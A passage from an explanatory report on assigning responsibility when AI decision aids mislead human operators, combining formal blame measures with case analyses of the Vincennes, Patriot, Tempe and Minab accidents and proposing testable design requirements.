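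*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a strict version of the idea that people are responsible if they could have done otherwise, requiring that the person could have taken an action that guaranteed prevention whatever anyone else did. By this standard the battery's officer is responsible for every airliner it shoots down, because withholding authorisation always prevents the shot. But an officer who always withheld it would leave the port undefended, so when applying the test of time, evidence and authority, the investigator has to establish whether the officer could have told this particular aircraft from an attacker.

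The next table shows what the answers imply.

| Was the information faulty? | Did the AI breach its requirement? | Did the person have time, evidence and authority? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Yes | The person |
| No | – | No | The design of the task, for example too many tracks for one officer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The AI and the person |
| Yes | Yes | No | The AI |
| Yes | No | Yes | The person, and possibly the design that relied on the person's check |
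| Yes | No | No | The design |

"The AI" here means a component that did not meet its requirement. The people who developed and tested it are accountable for that, since software can't be. The unaided test is not in the table because it concerns how much difference the aid made, not whether anyone neglected a duty. Investigators should ask who set the conditions for every row, including those where the person failed. For example, an officer may have skipped a telephone call because the commander had reprimanded others for being slow.

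The airliner accident belongs in the last row because the information was faulty, nobody had required the aid to use a current route, and the officer could check the information only against the old map.

### Eight wrong engagements

In the earlier example of 1,000 harmless tracks, the aid marked 20 as hostile and the officer engaged 8 of them. Without the aid, the officer would have engaged 5 of those 20. If those 5 are among the 8, the other 3 are induced errors.

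The aid still reduces wrong engagements from 15 to 9, so switching it off to avoid the three errors it induces would lead to more errors overall. But the lower total doesn't help the people in those three aircraft, who would have been safe without the aid. Straitouri and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and harm when they tested their method on human predictions from two studies.

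Suppose the 20 wrong labels are within the accepted error rate, so the AI breached no requirement. Telephone records show that in two of the eight cases the officer had time to make the required call to air traffic control but did not. In the other six there was no time. According to the table, the officer failed in the first two cases, and the design may have failed too because it relied on the call. In the other six, only the design failed. This division is separate from the split into five and three, because an officer who skips a required call might also have fired without the aid.

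The two divisions also require different evidence. An investigator can read the first from telephone records and timestamps. The second depends on what would have happened without the aid, and the battery's log records only what the officer did after seeing the label. A trial comparing officers with and without the aid can estimate the totals, 8 and 5, but not how far they overlap. In principle, a wrong label could make officers suspicious enough to hold fire on exactly the five aircraft they would have engaged alone, and lead them to engage eight others, in which case all eight engagements would be induced errors. From the totals alone, an investigator can therefore conclude only that the aid induced between three and eight of the engagements. For an accident picked at random from the eight, the chance that the aid induced it is between 38% and 100%.

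Narrowing this range requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues examine decision aids that give people a short list of answers and require them to choose from it. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it. They call this natural but impossible to verify. At the battery, the equivalent assumption is that a wrong "hostile" mark never makes an officer less likely to fire. That is plausible, but a surprising mark could also prompt a telephone call that saves the aircraft.

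The battery could instead make officers record a judgement before they see the mark, as the Swedish eardrum experiment did. The log would then come closer to showing what the officer would have decided without the mark, although a quick first judgement is not the same as a decision made alone with the full 60 seconds.

The result also depends on what the investigator compares the wrong label with. The officer would have engaged five of the aircraft with no label, but probably almost none with correct labels, since the officer engages only about one in 1,000 correctly labelled tracks. The developer's lawyer would prefer to say that the aid caused three wrong engagements, and the airline's lawyer that it caused eight. Both figures are defensible, so an investigator should state which comparison a figure uses.

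### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposes a mathematical definition of responsibility. It treats an act as a cause if the outcome depends on it, perhaps only after some other facts have changed. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes that would make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

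In a simple model of the battery, the officer fires if the label is "hostile" or if the officer independently judges the target to be hostile. In the three induced errors, only the label is a reason to fire, so it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the officer's judgement has 0. In the other five engagements, both are reasons to fire. Either one would affect the outcome only if the other were changed first, so each has degree 1/2. But the officer's command to fire has degree 1 in all eight cases, because no missile flies without it. The officer's degree of responsibility therefore depends on whether the analyst models the officer's judgement or the command. The degrees also don't add up to 1, so nobody can use them directly to divide compensation.

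Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

This definition makes the officer's training crucial. An officer who believes "hostile, 87%" expects a 13% chance of hitting a harmless aircraft, which gives a degree of blame of 0.13. In an earlier example, only 9 of an aid's 19 hostile marks were correct. An officer who knew that would have expected a 53% chance, which gives a degree of blame of 0.53. Chockler and Halpern note that what a person should have known may matter more in law than what the person did know. If nobody told the officer about the 9 in 19, the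 officer is less to blame, but the calculation does not show who should be blamed instead.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal, because this is known to affect what people call a cause. An officer's rare decision to fire may therefore seem more like a cause than a map that has been a few hours out of date every day for months.

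Measures of individual blame can also understate a group's responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. None could have changed much alone, so each has almost no blame, although the group clearly deserves it. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate how much each possible group could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating. They reduce this figure if coordination would have been difficult, since nobody should blame fishermen who could not communicate.

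They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each member's added contribution across every order in which the members could join. Suppose that, after allowing for costs, the officer alone could have lowered the chance of the accident by 0.2, air-defence command alone by 0.6, and both together by 0.7. The officer adds 0.2 when joining first and 0.1 when joining second, so the officer's share is the average, 0.15. Command adds 0.6 when joining first and 0.5 when joining second, so its share is 0.55. The two shares add up to 0.7.

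Friedenberg and Halpern prove that only the Shapley value meets a set of conditions they consider desirable. Their definition does not specify the costs or whose beliefs to use for the probabilities, so somebody still has to choose both. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this line of work to systems in which chance also affects the outcome. This could suit the battery, although an investigator would still need the probabilities.

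### How much the officer adds to the label

Douer and Meyer measure how much of a decision the machine's output leaves to the person. If *Y* is the aid's label and *Z* is the decision to engage or not, the person's responsibility is:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

H(*Z*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the officer's decision, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The ratio H(*Z* | *Y*)/H(*Z*) is 0 if the officer always follows the label, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the decisions have no connection with it. For the battery's 1,000 harmless tracks, the entropy is 0.074 bits before the label is known and 0.031 bits afterwards, so the ratio is 42%.

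Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies targets but leaves the decision to a person. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person to the difference between targets and other objects, the person's responsibility fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as sensitive, the person's responsibility was close to 0. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may make the final decision and still have very little effect on the outcome. In their model, it made no difference whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless the person objected. However, the model doesn't include time pressure, which makes the battery's mass-attack mode so dangerous.

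The model also assumes that the person knows how good the machine is, makes the best use of all information and observes something the machine does not. The battery's officer, who uses the same map as the aid, doesn't meet the last condition. A later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), also calculates responsibility from people's observed behaviour and treats their own sense of responsibility separately.

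A high score doesn't mean the person decides well. An officer who ignored the aid and tossed a coin for every track would score 100%. The 42% is also an average over many decisions, so it is not the officer's share of responsibility for any particular accident. The measure seems more useful for comparing designs in advance, for example to check whether an "approve" button gives the officer any real influence.

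### A person who was consulted and misled

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. Their own framework compares two policies, *a*, in which the person and the AI work together, and *a′*, in which the person works alone:

δ(*a*, *a′*) = max{0, P(wrong | *a*) − P(wrong | *a′*)}

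The formula then multiplies the result by a discount factor of at most 1 to account for any time or money the AI saves. The battery's wrong engagements fall from 1.5% to 0.9% with the aid, so the aid's blameworthiness is 0, even though it induced at least three of them. Applied only to the 20 mislabelled tracks, the formula gives 40% − 25% = 15%, which corresponds to the three extra engagements. A favourable average can therefore hide harm in a small group of cases.

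Qi and colleagues classify individual errors in a system where the AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. They call an error inevitable if the person working alone would also have made it, and avoidable if not. They tried the framework on a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Type of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray study |
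|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
| Inevitable, unflagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The person | 2 |

The framework does not properly account for a person whom the AI consulted and misled. The battery's officer decides on every track, so every case is in effect flagged. The three induced errors are avoidable, because the officer would have been right without the AI. Qi and colleagues assign avoidable errors to the AI and the designer of the flagging, reasoning that asking a person would have prevented them. But the officer was asked in these three cases, and the label on the display caused the errors. The other five errors are inevitable and flagged, so the framework makes the officer responsible for all of them, even if there was no time to call air traffic control.

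The X-ray study could not have revealed this gap. A second image-recognition model played the doctor and received only the X-ray, so the first model's answer could not mislead it. The paper's definitions also divide inevitable errors into flagged and unflagged, while its conclusion divides avoidable errors that way. A category for flagged but avoidable errors would be a sensible addition. Responsibility for these would start with whoever chose what the person saw, and would extend to the person only if they had the time, evidence and authority to notice the fault.

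### Classifying an error and explaining it

Accident investigators rarely use these formulas. Harris and Li (2010), in *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, describe HFACS as the most widely used framework for analysing human factors in accidents. Originally a tool for US naval aviation, HFACS sorts causes into four levels, each with its own categories: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An analyst might code the airliner accident as a "decision error" by the officer, a problem in the "technological environment", "inadequate supervision" and a flawed "organisational process".

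Standard codes make it possible to compare hundreds of accidents. Harris and Li cite several studies that found fairly strong statistical links between the levels, which suggests that senior managers' decisions affect what happens at the front line. But the codes are too coarse to separate induced errors from others. Of the eight wrong engagements, HFACS would probably class the two with skipped calls as violations and the other six as decision errors. It would also use "decision error" for an officer who drew the wrong conclusion from a correct label.

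Critics say that HFACS categorises accidents without analysing them. One of them, Dekker, argues that it merely moves human error higher up the organisation. Harris and Li add that it concentrates too much on the last error and deals poorly with accidents that involve several organisations. The battery's accident involves at least two, since air traffic control announced the new route and the battery did not record it. Harris and Li combine HFACS with control flaws from STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, to explain how a problem at one level or in one organisation leads to another problem elsewhere.

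CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the same theory to past accidents. The investigator draws the control structure and works out what each controller believed, what information it had and why its actions made sense at the time. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes: the events, the people and conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed.

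Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance increased the heat when it was already too high and did not respond to alarms, so in hindsight they appear to bear much of the responsibility. But nobody had trained them to start up the plant, the sensors gave them incomplete or wrong temperatures, and no display showed how fast the temperature was rising. They thought alarms were normal during start-up. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown that it could not, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

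The operators' decision would get much the same HFACS code even if the temperature readings had been accurate. CAST shows the difference, so it suits accidents involving faulty AI information better, but it takes more work. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, reports that a lack of time and knowledge has limited CAST's use in healthcare, where in-depth incident analyses often focus on blaming front-line staff. A reasonable compromise is to classify minor incidents with HFACS and use CAST for serious ones, or for a group of minor ones that share a code.

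### Who should answer for the decision

CAST deliberately avoids the question of blame, but courts, employers and newspapers do not. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

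At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. No instrument directly showed the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The presidential commission described systemic problems at length, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Newspapers reported the accident as human error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a current example, in which a medical chatbot recommends a drug that could harm the patient and the nurse gets the blame for not catching the error.

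Elish also discusses a case in which newspapers blamed the computer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had given patients massive overdoses. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators had no way to know that anything was wrong apart from patients' reports of pain. A moral crumple zone therefore seems more likely when an accident makes news immediately and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it, as the battery's officer would.

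Elish chose well-known accidents and studied public perceptions of them, mostly in the United States, so her cases don't show how often this happens. Experiments give her some support. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a shared mistake when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as that human. The effect may be small for advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when someone followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (35.7 against 37.8 points). They did not punish the decision-maker any differently.

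There are also good reasons to keep a person answerable. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that people, not machines, should make all the moral decisions in a military team. They describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. An investigation that blames only "the system" can have the same result. Someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to make the telephone call, or to refuse an aid that nobody can check. The AIHR paper describes the tendency to hold humans responsible as a possible benefit for organisations, because it makes clear who has to exercise judgement.

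This argument supports making someone answerable, but it doesn't show that the officer should be that person. Having to explain a decision is also different from deserving punishment for it. Leveson's control loops suggest a way to choose who should answer, because they show each controller's responsibility, authority and accountability together. If an organisation holds people accountable for something they had no authority to change, it has probably chosen the wrong people. It is fair to hold the officer accountable for skipping a required call when there was time to make it. Air-defence command should answer for the staffing and the map, and whoever accepted 20 wrong marks in 1,000 should sign for that figure before the battery enters service. In mass-attack mode the officer can't check a track in time to object, so whoever switched that mode on should answer for what the battery shoots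 down.

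## Four accidents analysed: Vincennes, Patriot, Tempe and Minab

The battery's accident is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for a fighter. In three later accidents, people also relied on a machine that gave them wrong information or none. Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

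The systems on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries applied rules that people had written and did not use machine learning. The Uber car used machine learning to recognise objects. Maven, the US military's targeting software in the Iran war, also uses it for this, but it is not publicly known whether any learned component helped to select the school. The two older accidents are still relevant because an operator looking at a label usually can't tell whether a written rule or a neural network produced it.

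### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Airbus climbed along its normal route to Dubai, which took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

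The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its sensor data and many of the operators' actions. A team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
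| Identification signal | Only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send | A Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude around the decision to fire | More than 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed around the decision to fire | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Nearly steady, inside the air route | Turning into an attack position |

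The equipment contributed to the wrong identification. The identification supervisor read the Mode II code on a separate indicator, which picked up replies only from a certain distance. After the supervisor selected an aircraft, this distance did not follow it. It stayed set to the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Investigators concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by unusual atmospheric conditions. The signal would then have been real but from the wrong aircraft, which is the "other than" fault in the battery's table.

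Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the label "F-14" came from the crew. An operator then attached it to the track on the large screens, where everyone in the control room could see it. Anyone who checked the spoken report against the screens would have found the same mistake.

The consoles showed the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the operator who coordinated information about aircraft repeatedly announced that it was descending. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator read out distances and others heard them as altitudes. This is plausible because the distance fell from 15 to 10 nautical miles while the altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could easily have sounded like an aircraft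 losing height.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The airliner's track was first numbered 4474, but Aegis changed it to 4131 to match the number used by another American ship, USS Sides. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

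The recordings partly support this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474, which was flying at 448 knots, much closer to the crew's figure of 445 knots than the airliner's real speed was. But the system dropped that track 40 seconds later, so the mix-up can't easily explain the last reports of falling altitude. Fogarty's team ruled out a track crossover because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. That does not rule out someone having asked about the old number.

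Rogers had little chance to discover any of this. He learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, while he was also directing the fight against the gunboats. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of falling altitude and his decision. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude. His air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console but did not look at it. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the Sides had concluded that it was an airliner but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had better radar information.

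Fogarty found no negligence by any US personnel. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Time magazine reported that the blame had fallen on the men rather than the machines.

That summary fits the altitude error best. By the attribution tests described earlier, a person misreported correct information, and the adviser could have checked it at a glance. The identification error began with an indicator that could show one aircraft's signal while the operator had selected another. Rogers had neither the time nor a suitable display to check for himself. Crowe's recommendations also suggest that the design contributed, since he wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft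 was climbing or descending, and further work on how Aegis presented information.

Two requirements would have addressed these faults. The large screen must take altitude directly from the sensors and show it for any track the crew may engage, with an arrow for climbing or descending. The identification indicator must follow the selected aircraft automatically, a change Fogarty also asked the Navy to investigate. To test the first requirement, an instructor could give captains in a simulator a false spoken report that an aircraft is descending and count how many notice the contradiction with the screen before they fire.

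### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended coalition forces against ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

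The Patriot software classified targets by how they flew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* explains that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight path met these criteria, and the screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.

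The crew had about a minute to decide. The target did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. A missile would not have answered either, so the silence seemed to confirm the label. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it had lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it appeared to the aircrew to be working. The battery was operating alone because its own communications equipment had not arrived, so it was hard for the crew to ask anyone else.

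Waiting would have been the most useful check. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real missile. The crew's training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very small error rate is dangerous. If the software labelled all nine missiles correctly but also labelled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, about four of its 13 missile labels would be wrong, or nearly a third. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the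 actual share of wrong engagements at 18%, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements.

Britain's defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado. Caplin (2004) added that no single cause was to blame and listed contributory factors, including the failed identification equipment. The Defense Science Board looked at the wider system and found three shortfalls: electronic identification worked very poorly, air-defence systems did not share information well, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board had too little data to establish the exact causes of each incident.

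The software mislabelled the Tornado by applying its criteria as written, and the crew had no independent way to disprove the label. This was mainly a failure of design, but "the battery misidentified the aircraft" could suggest that the crew made the original mistake. The case also resembles that of the battery's outdated map, because the available check seemed to support a wrong label.

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire, so this would help only if operators also had better evidence. The Board's other recommendations, to repair the identification system and improve the links between units, seem more important.

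A possible requirement is that the software must not label an aircraft on an ordinary approach to an airfield as a missile, even if the aircraft sends no identification. Engineers could test this by replaying recorded approaches without the identification signals. If 1,000 approaches produced no false label, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%, but that could still mean more than 100 false labels in 41,000 sorties. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without an error. They would also have to check that the software still identified real missiles under the narrower criteria.

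A second requirement would cover batteries that have lost contact with headquarters. Such a battery could switch off its radar when a lone anti-radiation missile appears to approach, since the missile homes on the radar's signals. This would protect friendly aircraft but leave the area undefended while the radar was off, so commanders would have to decide in advance when that risk was acceptable.

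### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed her. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes what the software did next.

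| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | It did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | It treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | It switched between "stationary" and "moving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | First stationary, then moving along the next lane |
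| 1.5 | An unknown object | It planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | It recognised the danger but delayed its response for one second |
| 0.2 | – | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

This is the "unsteady" fault in the battery's table. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier movement to predict her path. It therefore failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road, although the car's sensors had tracked her throughout. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Machine learning was involved in the changing labels, but engineers had chosen to discard the movement history and had left jaywalkers out of the design.

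They had also chosen the one-second delay, to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake fully only if this could prevent the collision altogether. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 23 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 69 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed it to about 25 km/h by the time it reached her. It actually hit her at about 63 km/h.

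The driver received no warning until the alarm, which came far too late for her to respond. After the crash, she told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display, but investigators concluded from video and other evidence that her phone had been distracting her. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The street was lit, and investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

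The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention because the machine usually works. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

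The criminal case was against the driver alone. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Both the driver and the design failed. The driver had the time, evidence and authority to act, but the design relied on one person to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happened. The NTSB's findings are largely consistent with this analysis, whereas the criminal case held only the driver responsible. That decision need not be wrong, because a court has to decide whether the accused committed a crime, not how to prevent the next accident. It would still be a poor guide for an engineer. It also resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although this driver had more control than many of the operators Elish describes.

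Several requirements could have prevented the death or made it less likely:

- The software must keep an object's movement history when its label changes.
- The car must brake as soon as it recognises an imminent collision, even if braking can only reduce the impact.
- The car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than two seconds, and stop safely if the driver does not look back.

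The two-second threshold is invented. The first two requirements change the design and would help even if the driver never looked up, so they deserve priority over the third. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the engineers already knew which case they had to fix. A better test would use pedestrians, bicycles and pushchairs in situations that the developers had not seen.

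The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, require safety assessments from companies testing such vehicles (NHTSA, 2020). An assessment might have exposed both the system's failure to account for jaywalkers and the reliance on a single driver.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The number of deaths is disputed. Iranian state media reported that the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

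Unlike the other three accidents, Minab has no published investigation report. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Almost everything known about the decision therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists, often anonymously.

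The US military had classified the school's site years earlier as an Iranian naval facility. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post, and described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. This information apparently never reached the people who selected the target.

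Officials also blame over-reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

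Both sides may be right. If Central Command relied on the software to find old data and Palantir never designed it to do so, nobody was checking for old data. Similarly, the battery's map was outdated because nobody was responsible for updating it. A control structure that assigned "detect outdated target data" to a particular person or component could have revealed the gap before the war.

Another account is harder to reconcile with this one. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency". It is unclear whether the staff who expected Maven to flag old data ever saw these warnings. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, but the article points out that reviewers with outdated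 information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.

AI's role in selecting the school is equally uncertain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Maven worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Neither account establishes that Claude suggested the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

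Even if a person made the final decision, that would not establish who or what failed, just as it did not on the Vincennes or in the Patriot battery. The important unknowns are what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they had, whether they could get a recent image, and who decided that old intelligence was acceptable.

If reviewers saw a clear warning and had time to check the site, they failed, and so did any commander who pressed them to skip the check. If the warning never reached them, or they had no time to act on it, the failure lies mainly in the design and organisation of the targeting process. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the administration, summarises Bloomberg's findings and also mentions staffing cuts. The headline overstates the evidence, because the officials the article cites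 describe AI as one of several causes.

People can dismiss a warning, so a stronger safeguard would be to require the software to block approval of a fixed target until a named analyst has compared a current image with the one used to classify the target. Analysts' notes about changes to the site would also have to appear in the same record. To test this, inspectors could take a realistic target list and add 59 sites whose use has changed. If the process stopped all 59, they could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar sites.

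Checking 1,000 targets in one day means checking one every 86 seconds. If each comparison took 20 minutes, an invented figure, the work would take about 333 hours and need 14 analysts on duty at all times. The military could do much of it before a planned campaign begins. If it had too few analysts, the requirement would force it to approve fewer targets. Commanders might resist this, but it would make the trade-off visible.

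### Comparing the four accidents

In at least three of the accidents, correct information was available but did not influence the decision in time. The Vincennes had the airliner's altitude on its consoles, the Uber car had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, and an analyst had recorded the change at Minab years earlier. A more accurate sensor would have done little in these cases. The Patriot accident is different because the battery's own equipment gave no sign that the Tornado was friendly.

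The table applies the attribution tests to all four. The entries for Minab are provisional.

| Accident | State of the information | Person's chance to detect the fault | Official or reported attribution | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct altitude on consoles but not on the large screens; misleading identification signal | Good for the adviser, poor for the captain | Crew errors under stress, but no negligence; Crowe held Iran principally responsible | Differs: the displays and the identification indicator share the fault with the crew |
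| Patriot (Tornado) | Wrong missile label; no identification signal | Poor: about a minute and no independent source | Misidentification by the battery, with several contributory factors | Differs in emphasis: mainly the design, because the crew received a wrong label they could not check |
| Tempe | Unstable labels inside the car; no warning to the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact | Good if she had watched the road | NTSB: the driver, with Uber contributing; criminal case: the driver alone | Close to the NTSB's findings, but wider than the criminal case: both the driver and the design failed |
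| Minab | Outdated record of the site; correct note in a separate system | Unknown: accounts differ on the warnings, and the time available is not public | No published findings; officials cited by the press blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI | Open: probably a failure to assign the job of finding old data, and possibly also of reviewers or commanders who ignored warnings |

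## Judging whether the analysis is good enough

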